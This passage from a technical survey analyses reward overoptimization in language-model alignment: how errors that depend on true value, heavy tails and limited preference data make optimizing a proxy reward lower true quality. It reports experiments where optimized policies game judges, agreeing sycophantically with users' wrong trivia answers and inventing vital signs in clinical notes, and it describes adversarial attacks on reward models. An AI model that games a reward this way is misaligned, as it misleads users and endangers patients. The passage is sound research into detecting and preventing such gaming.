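Var_θ(V) + θ Cov_θ(V, σ²(V)).

At θ = 0, the only remaining term is the variance of V, so true value always rises at first. Checking the initial slope, or the correlation between value and error, will not reveal a problem. If better outputs have noisier scores, the second term is positive and true value rises faster than it would with a perfect reward at the same β.

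Even if the error is Gaussian at every true value, the upper tail of the proxy reward doesn't necessarily fall faster than every exponential. For example, if V is Gaussian with variance 1 and σ²(v) = v², the mean of exp(U/β) is infinite for every β ≤ 1, so no optimal policy exists for those values of β.

In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues use an example of this kind of dependence to show that an obvious way of weakening independence fails. V is Gaussian with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. They state that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to 0 as the threshold t rises, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1.

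An output outside the noisy band passes a high threshold t only if its true value V exceeds t, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). An output inside the band with true value v needs an error of at least t − v, which has a probability of roughly exp(−(t − v)²/8). The second probability is far larger, so nearly all accepted outputs come from the band. Within the band, the required error is smallest at v = 1, and accepted outputs concentrate just below 1 as t rises. Their average true value is 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.85 at t = 30. The limit would be zero if the error in the band were heavy-tailed, because a slightly larger error would then be almost as likely, and an output's true value within the band would have almost no effect on its chance of acceptance.

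The corrected example still supports the footnote's argument, since V is unbounded and its mean would go to infinity if the error were independent of V. Here the mean can't exceed 1 in the limit. Tilting has the same limit but doesn't approach it steadily. The mean true value reaches 0.46 near θ = 0.85, falls to 0.43 near θ = 1.4, then rises to 0.77 at θ = 5. Moving the noisy band to values between −2 and −1 would change the limit to −1, which is worse than the base policy.

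### Right and wrong answers

In the simplest case, answers have only two levels of quality, right and wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) considers questions whose answers can be checked, and models best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of answer have Gaussian scores, with a higher mean for right answers and a larger variance for wrong ones, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows.

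The same condition applies to tilting. Suppose the base policy is right half the time, right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then d = 1 and s = 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, so the log-odds of a right answer are θ − 0.625θ².

| θ = 1/β | Accuracy | Proxy gain | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 57% | 0.7 | 0.13 |
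| 0.8 | 60% | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 | 50% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 2.4 | 23% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7% | 6.1 | 10.2 |

Between θ = 0.8 and θ = 1.6, the proxy gain doubles while accuracy falls back to its starting value. Accuracy peaks where right and wrong answers have the same average score after tilting (1.8 for both), so that proxy reward and correctness have zero covariance.

The chance that an answer is right also falls at high scores. By Bayes' rule, it peaks at 69 percent for a score of 1.8 and is only 12 percent for a score of 5. But fewer than one base-policy answer in 4,000 scores above 5, so a labelled sample of ordinary size would probably contain none.

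For best-of-n, Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by setting the approximate maximum scores of the two groups equal,

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Solving for n gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

or e² ≈ 7.4 in the example. They describe this as the scale at which wrong answers catch up, not the exact optimum. A direct calculation for the example puts the peak at n = 5, with an accuracy of 65 percent. Accuracy is back to 50 percent at n of about 60 and down to 21 percent at n = 1,000. Best-of-n has a higher peak than tilting because it gives less weight to extreme scores, which are mostly wrong here.

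Real reward models often meet the condition. Yano and colleagues report score statistics for six reward models on three combinations of problem set and answering model. Right answers had the higher mean in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both parts of the condition held for about 71 percent of individual problems. However, a larger variance doesn't always mean a heavier upper tail. In two thirds of the cases, the wrong answers' scores were skewed downwards, so part of their extra variance comes from very low scores, which do no harm. The Gaussian formula probably predicts the turning point too early in those cases.

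Yano and colleagues also use the formula as a stopping rule that needs no labels. After an initial batch of samples, they fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores, treat the component with the higher mean as the right answers, and stop sampling once n passes the estimated n*. This would swap the two groups on the 11 percent of problems where wrong answers scored higher on average. The swap is harmful mainly when right answers also have the larger variance, because more sampling would then have helped. Only 1.4 percent of all problems met both conditions.

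### Rare outputs with a bounded error

A bounded error is the safest kind when it is independent of true value, because the error levels off while true value continues to rise, but it can be as harmful as any other kind when the two are dependent. In the model by Dandapanthula and colleagues from the first section, the error never exceeds 2. There, 1 percent of the base policy's outputs have true value −1 and proxy reward 1, and the rest score 0 on both.

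If the current policy returns bad outputs with probability q, the covariance of V and U is −q(1 − q). Under the base policy this is about −0.01, so true value falls from the start, but too slowly to notice. At β = 0.22, half of the outputs are bad and the slope is 25 times as steep, at −0.25. True value then approaches −1, the lowest possible. A policy that returns only bad outputs can have a KL divergence from the base policy as low as log 100, or 4.6 nats, so even a moderate KL budget does not prevent this outcome.

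The same paper includes a test that comes close to this model. A language model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and it could choose only the correct answer or the user's. The judge was a language model instructed to reward agreement. Instead of training the answering model, Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the exact tilted policy from its probabilities. The error rate rose from 3.1 percent to 37.7 percent at β = 0.25. Because they designed the judge to be sycophantic, the test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is.

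The experiment on clinical notes has a more natural source of dependence. The judge's scoring criteria rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, so notes with invented vital signs scored well even though the invention made them worse. The same defect therefore lowered a note's true value and raised its error.

### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish the weak (useless) and strong (harmful) forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation between the measure and the goal among the highest-scoring options. The correlation is close to zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form.

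*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* mostly uses the average true value instead, in the limit of a very high threshold. The Goodhart effect is weak if this average stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it approaches the minimum. The paper adds a *benign* effect, in which the correlation vanishes but the true value approaches its maximum. If the true value approaches its maximum and the correlation stays positive, there is no Goodhart effect.

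| Case | Mean true value at very high thresholds | Effect under the later definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians | no limit | benign |
| Noisy band from −1 to 1 | tends to 1, though V has no maximum | weak |
| Gaussians with ρ = −0.6 in the running example | falls without limit | strong |
| Right and wrong answers | accuracy tends to 0 | strong |
| Rare overrated outputs | −1, the minimum | strong |

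The benign label depends on selecting outputs by threshold. A high threshold leaves little variation in proxy reward among the accepted outputs, which alone weakens the correlation between V and U. In the running example with independent errors, that correlation is 0.45 under the base policy and about 0.1 among outputs that score above 10. Under tilting it stays at 0.45, so the same reward would show no Goodhart effect.

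The same paper also concludes, too broadly, that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed. The proof covers jointly Gaussian variables whose error has the smaller variance, for which the effect is benign. In the example of right and wrong answers above, the errors are Gaussian at each level of quality, but accuracy still tends to zero.

Matching the variances wouldn't prevent this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier power-law tail at worse levels. The average goal among the top-scoring options then falls without limit. Tilting can't be applied to a power-law error, but a light-tailed error can fail in the same way. Suppose that right answers are worth 1 and wrong answers 0, and that the error has mean zero and variance 1 in both groups but is Gaussian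 for right answers and a centred Poisson variable for wrong ones. Accuracy starts at 50 percent, peaks at 69 percent near θ = 1.15, returns to 50 percent at θ = 1.87, and falls to 0.02 percent at θ = 3.

Dependence can even reverse the rule that heavier tails do more damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example with an exponential goal and a power-law error that tends to be larger when the goal is close to zero. The error's tail falls like x^(1−b), and the average goal above threshold m shrinks in proportion to m^(1−b). A lighter tail (larger b) therefore does more damage. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by 4 when b = 3 and by 16 when b = 5.

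### Would a variance penalty help?

If noisy outputs receive an undeserved bonus, an obvious reply is to subtract it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty of the right form. They treat the reward of each output as uncertain, and imagine an adversary who can change its distribution for the worse but pays β for each nat of KL divergence. If the reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the worst case is equivalent to a certain reward of

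μ − σ²/(2β).

This correction is exact for errors with variance σ²(v). Under tilting, the errors add θ²σ²(v)/2 to the log-weight of true value v, the same amount as an extra reward of σ²(v)/(2β). Subtracting that reward leaves only θv, so the optimized policy has the same distribution of true value as one trained on a perfect reward. In the example with right and wrong answers at θ = 1.6, the penalty is 0.8 for right answers and 1.8 for wrong ones, which raises accuracy from 50 to 83 percent.

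But to apply this penalty, a developer has to know which answers are wrong, and with that knowledge they could reward correctness directly. The correction is useful only if something observable, such as an answer's topic or format, determines the error variance. Suppose value and error are independent within each topic, and the developer has estimated each topic's error variance from trusted labels. Subtracting that variance divided by 2β from the reward then removes the bonus, even if the developer doesn't know how good a particular answer is.

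The variance in the formula by Hahami and colleagues measures uncertainty about the reward of one output, and can be estimated, for instance, from the disagreement between several reward models. The bonus instead depends on how much errors vary across outputs of the same quality. Disagreement is a reasonable substitute for this variation if the models disagree most where their errors vary most, but a developer would have to check this against labels.

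A penalty can also correct for the same noise twice. If μ is already the calibrated expected true value of each output, tilting by μ gives the best expected trade-off between true value and KL. Any further deduction that differs between outputs worsens that trade-off, and is worthwhile only to guard against the calibration being wrong.

Small ensembles make the variance estimate unreliable. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, its relative error is about 71 percent. For the wrong answers in the example, the penalty of 1.8 points would be off by about 1.3 points, more than the average score difference between right and wrong answers. These mistakes become part of the reward error, and the policy will favor outputs whose variance the ensemble underestimates.

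When the errors are skewed, their variance alone does not determine the bonus. The full bonus is βψ_v(1/β), where ψ_v is the cumulant generating function of the error at true value v. It depends on the upper tail of the error, while the adversary's worst case depends on the lower tail of the uncertain reward. The bonus and the worst-case deduction are equal for a Gaussian but not for the Poisson error with one undeserved point per flattering phrase. At θ = 3, the bonus for that error is 5.4 points. The Gaussian formula would deduct 1.5 points, and the exact worst-case formula, applied to a reward with the same Poisson distribution, would deduct only 0.7.

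A variance penalty also doesn't correct consistent errors. In the model with rare bad outputs, every bad output has an error of exactly 2, so the error variance and the penalty are both zero at each level of quality. An ensemble wouldn't reveal the problem either if all its members had learned to overrate the same outputs. The correct amount to deduct is the average error, and estimating it requires labels on the bad outputs.

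## Do trained reward models behave as the Gaussian case predicts?

An experimenter can check the Gaussian case's predictions without fitting any parameters. When the proxy reward and the true value are each measured in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, the proxy gain under tilting should be √(2K) and the true gain r√(2K), where r is the correlation between the two under the base policy. Plotted against √K, both gains are straight lines, and their ratio is constant. The lines have the same form when Gaussian value and error are correlated, so a good match would support the Gaussian shape but would not show that value and error are independent.

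Experimenters usually average over many prompts, and the spread of rewards differs from prompt to prompt. If every prompt has the same β, the average proxy gain is the mean of σ_U²/β and the average divergence K is the mean of σ_U²/(2β²), so the gain is still proportional to √K. The average true gain is also still proportional to the average proxy gain, so averaging over Gaussian prompts can't explain a downturn in a measured curve of true reward.

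The beginning of the curve is a weak test, because almost any reward produces a square-root curve under weak optimization. The Gaussian case differs from others only under stronger optimization.

Since nobody observes true value, most of these experiments use a large reward model, the *gold* model, in place of human judges. Researchers train a smaller proxy on the gold model's labels, then optimize against the proxy and measure how the gold score changes.

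### The tails of reward scores

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat, each beginning with five random tokens.

One tool was the normal probability plot, which graphs the sorted scores against the values expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size. Gaussian scores fall on a straight line, and a heavy upper tail curves above it. Another was the Hill estimator, which takes the k highest scores, divides each by the (k+1)th highest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail falls like x^(−a), this average stays near 1/a over a wide range of k, so a flat stretch in a plot of the average against k is a sign of a heavy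 tail. For a light tail, the average keeps drifting towards zero as k shrinks.

Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked approximately normal, although the Starling scores had a left skew and their Hill plot did not stabilize. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and a plot against the exponential distribution had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere, which Kwa and colleagues considered consistent with a light tail.

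We can't tell from an estimate near 0.20 whether the tail falls like x^(−5), as that value nominally implies, or like a Gaussian. A Gaussian centred at zero gives an estimate of 0.21 from its top 5 percent, 0.13 from its top 1 percent and 0.08 from its top 0.1 percent. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every score, and reward models have no natural zero.

Kwa and colleagues put more weight on Llama's texts, because Llama is a more realistic base policy than a source of random tokens. They are right to, since the theory concerns errors over the base policy's outputs. However, 16,000 Gaussian draws reach only about four standard deviations above the mean. That range covers nearly all the outputs of a policy whose mean reward has risen by two standard deviations, which requires a K of 2 nats, but the plots provide little evidence about stronger optimization.

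To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring sequences by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that returned this sequence 1 percent of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Tilting would leave the sequence's probability negligible unless β were below about 0.002. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search covered only a tiny part of the space, so it may have missed outputs that score higher and are also more likely.

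Two papers from 2026 add measurements. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, the scores of a small proxy trained on human preferences looked light-tailed before the researchers altered them. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold scores for four individual prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The theory describes a single prompt, and pooling prompts with different spreads can make the tails look heavier than they are for any one prompt.

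None of the four distributions was quite Gaussian. All had a longer lower tail, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. If error is independent of value, this skewness reduces the true gain. At the optimization strength where the Gaussian formula gives a true gain of one standard deviation, the skewness term alone subtracts 0.11 to 0.38 standard deviations. A flattening true-reward curve is weak evidence that error depends on value, because skewed true values can also flatten the curve.

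### From light-tailed rewards to light-tailed errors

These plots show the tails of rewards, not of errors. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed reward as a strong indication of light-tailed error. They note that V and X could both be heavy-tailed and cancel in the sum, but they don't expect this in practice.

If V and X are independent, the inference is sound, because the mean of exp(θU) is then the mean of exp(θV) times the mean of exp(θX), which is finite only if both factors are. The argument fails without independence, and V and X do not seem to be independent in real reward models.

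The exception may also be less unusual than they suggest. Suppose a judge gives scores from 0 to 10, but a few outputs are so disastrous that the true values have a heavy lower tail. The error is the score minus the true value, so it has a heavy upper tail even though the score is bounded. A light-tailed reward therefore doesn't rule out a heavy-tailed error, and the disastrous outputs matter most.

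The shape of the reward distribution also cannot show whether error depends on value. In the earlier example, right and wrong answers have Gaussian scores with different variances, and strong tilting drives accuracy towards zero. Yet the combined scores have a skewness of only −0.37 and a kurtosis 0.3 above that of a Gaussian, so their histogram is a slightly left-skewed bell, much like the one for Llama's texts.

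The reward's tail doesn't affect best-of-n. We could make the tail as light or as heavy as we like by applying an increasing function to every score, and best-of-n would still return the same outputs. Its performance depends on how true value varies with the rank of the score. The tail affects only methods that use the score's numerical value, such as tilting and most reinforcement learning.

### Why does true reward turn down?

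In the best-known measurements of true reward, from 2022, Gao and colleagues optimized against proxies trained on labels from a fixed gold model. The gold score rose roughly in proportion to √K and then fell. According to Aouad and colleagues, later researchers found the same rise and fall with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Almost any reward would produce the rise, but the fall is incompatible with jointly Gaussian value and error, whether independent or correlated. The fall alone doesn't show which assumption failed. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between value and error, because they proved that independent light-tailed errors can't cause overoptimization and the reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed. They suggest that outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike, so a policy that favors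 those outputs loses true value. They also note that better search methods might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open models lack.

If the error X is independent of the true value, a method that gives more weight to higher proxy rewards can't lower the mean true value below its level under the base policy, whatever the error's tail. If w(u) is the weight for proxy reward u, outputs with true value v have an average weight equal to the mean of w(v + X). This average never decreases as v increases, so better outputs gain at least as much weight on average as worse ones.

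The earlier factorization implies that, under exact tilting with independent errors, the mean true value never falls as the penalty weakens. With best-of-n, independent heavy-tailed errors can make it rise and then fall, as in the simulations by Kwa and colleagues, but not below its starting level. If true reward ends up below the base policy's under either method, error must depend on value. A trained policy is harder to interpret because it may favor some outputs over others with the same proxy reward.

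Score statistics from Yano and colleagues also give direct evidence of dependence, since wrong answers usually had more variable scores than right ones. This difference also shows why a reward model that does well on pairwise comparisons can still fail under stronger optimization. Best-of-two improves accuracy exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, but accuracy at large n depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. In the example of right and wrong answers, the right answer wins 71 percent of such pairs, but best-of-1,000 is usually wrong. Dependence is therefore the better-supported explanation, though the 2022 curves alone don't rule out heavy tails.

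### Training on deliberately heavier tails

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports experiments that deliberately changed the tail of the proxy reward. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model one third its size, with a KL penalty at β = 1, and judged the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. In some runs, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but makes a light-tailed score heavy-tailed.

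With the transformed scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising with K, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more severely, mostly prevented the collapse. These results show that heavy tails can make the gold reward collapse in KL-regularized training even when the ranking of outputs is unchanged.

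These results don't show that heavy tails caused the decline in the 2022 experiments. Raising scores to the eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256, and at β = 1 the tilt then multiplies that output's odds by e²⁵⁶ relative to an output with score zero. The transform therefore changes the tail and also removes most of the KL penalty's restraint on high-scoring outputs. Each curve also shows successive stages of a single training run at a fixed β, whereas the theory describes the optimal policies for different values of β.

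The August 2026 version of the paper adds a test in which heavy tails were not built into the scores. A policy trained to attack a reward model searched for token sequences with very high scores, even if they were nonsense as text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. The target reward kept climbing with K, but a second reward model's scores for the decoded text rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects.

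A Gaussian reward stays Gaussian under exact tilting, so the heavy tail is evidence against either Gaussian rewards or the assumption that training reached the optimum. But a tail can be heavier than a Gaussian's and still be lighter than every exponential. The attack also used an unusual setup in which the reward model received the response without the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about the tails in ordinary training.

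### How much improvement can the preference data support?

A proxy trained on more comparisons should make smaller errors and allow a larger true gain. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no simple law for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, which they derived by modeling the choice of a response as a choice among Gaussian random variables.

Their model has a large universe of possible responses, each with an independent true reward drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a candidate with probability p. The training data consist of M pairwise comparisons, chosen before anyone knows the prompt or the rewards. The base policy picks a candidate without any information about rewards, while the optimized policy can use the comparisons. Its true gain is then at most

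σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K is the square-root law. The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are candidates for a given prompt. The data carry no information about the prompt's other candidates, so any gain has to come from choosing well among the compared ones. The highest of N Gaussian draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and the 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing none of them.

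Suppose σ = 1 and p = 1 percent. With 600 comparisons, the data limit is 2.3, and it binds once K exceeds 2.6 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2, and it binds once K exceeds 8.7 nats. Increasing the data 500-fold therefore less than doubles the attainable gain, and doubling the data from there would add only 0.16.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed dataset achieves a gain of at least 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of the upper bound when K and M are large. The design compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their complete ranking. The same guarantee holds when annotators make Bradley-Terry errors, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the responses can be ranked reliably by their shares of wins.

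#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and training proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts, each with 300 pairs of responses, for up to 300,000 comparisons. In some runs they always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, and in others they drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

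They evaluated every proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For best-of-n they tried values of n up to 8,192, and for tilting they reweighted the same responses by the exponential of the proxy score. In both cases they recorded the highest average gold gain at any strength, then fitted the peaks from ten different values of M with a constant plus a multiple of some function of M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the fits had these R² values (the share of the variation in the peaks that each formula accounts for):

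| Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √(log M) from log M, which fits slightly better in both noisy rows. The two are hard to distinguish because √(log M) is almost linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where regressing one on the other gives an R² of about 0.998. For the larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) has R² values of 0.97 to 0.99 and a statistically significant advantage over log M. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels, its R² values are 0.963 for best-of-n and 0.953 for tilting, compared with 0.957 and 0.948 for log M.

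#### What the fits say about the theory

The mechanism in the proof can't be what produced the experimental results. In the theory, all of the gain comes from responses in the training comparisons, but the experiment evaluated on separate prompts, so the proxies had to generalize to responses that nobody had compared. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. Nobody knows its value for a real reward model, so developers can't yet use the formula to choose a KL budget.

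The independent Gaussian case also predicts that more data will help, because a larger M should reduce the error variance and raise λ. Best-of-8,192 would then have a true gain of about 3.8√λ standard deviations, which rises with M and can't exceed 3.8, though the Gaussian case doesn't predict exactly how the gain depends on M. It does predict that the largest n always gives the highest gold score, so a peak at a smaller n would be evidence against it. If the highest score is at 8,192, the search might only have stopped before reaching the peak.

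Aouad and colleagues estimated the effects of tilting by reweighting samples instead of training a policy. With Gaussian rewards, tilting the mean up by three standard deviations requires 4.5 nats of KL divergence, and only about 11 of the 8,192 responses to a prompt would score that high. Beyond this point, a reweighted sample poorly approximates the policy that tilting would produce. The results also don't cover training that falls short of the optimum.

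Finally, the theory doesn't explain why true reward falls. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, which is calibrated, so the true gain always equals the proxy gain. Allowing more KL can't reduce the best attainable proxy gain, so it can't reduce the true gain either. Once the data limit binds, true reward levels off. A larger KL budget is then useless but not harmful in this model, although Aouad and colleagues warn that it risks overoptimization. For true reward to fall, the trained proxy must differ systematically from the calibrated one.

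### Does checking the base policy's outputs prevent the damage?

In October 2026, Dandapanthula and colleagues published experiments testing whether a developer can find such differences by labelling typical outputs. In one, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. An automated judge scored the notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs. Only 1.6 percent of the untrained model's notes had three or more invented vital signs.

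The researchers gave eight labelled notes to another language model, which rewrote the judge's scoring criteria. The notes came from either the base policy or envelope sampling, which favors rare outputs of a policy already optimized against the judge. The researchers then trained the note-writing model on the revised judge's preferences and averaged the results over three runs.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
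|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labels on base-policy notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The original judge's completeness score rose in both cases, so it didn't reveal the difference. The failure with base-policy notes isn't surprising, because only 1.6 percent of them have three or more invented vital signs, and a random sample of eight has only a 12 percent chance of including one. Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but note quality improved by only 0.007 over the untrained model.

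The trivia sycophancy experiment from the previous section isolates the effect of choosing different outputs to label. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true score. Without any labels, tilting raised the original model's error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. Labeling 256 base-policy answers left the error rate above 33 percent, while labeling 256 envelope samples lowered it to 2.1 percent.

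About 97 percent of the base policy's answers were correct, so only about eight of the 256 labels went to wrong answers. Half of the envelope samples were wrong answers. Labeling both answers to all 58 questions would take about 450 draws from the envelope, but more than 14,000 from the base policy. The experiment exaggerates this difference compared with normal practice, because labeling one answer did not change the judge's scores for others.

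Both experiments contradict independence, since the outputs that the judge overrated were also worse than the rest. In the sycophancy experiment, the tilt was exact and accuracy fell below its starting level, which independent errors could not have caused. However, the researchers had designed that judge to be sycophantic. The overrating of invented vital signs was less artificial, but the evidence is less certain. The policy was trained rather than tilted exactly, and the reference scores came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, because physicians could not review thousands of notes. If GPT-5.6 Terra overrates some of the same features as the judge, the measured quality is too high.
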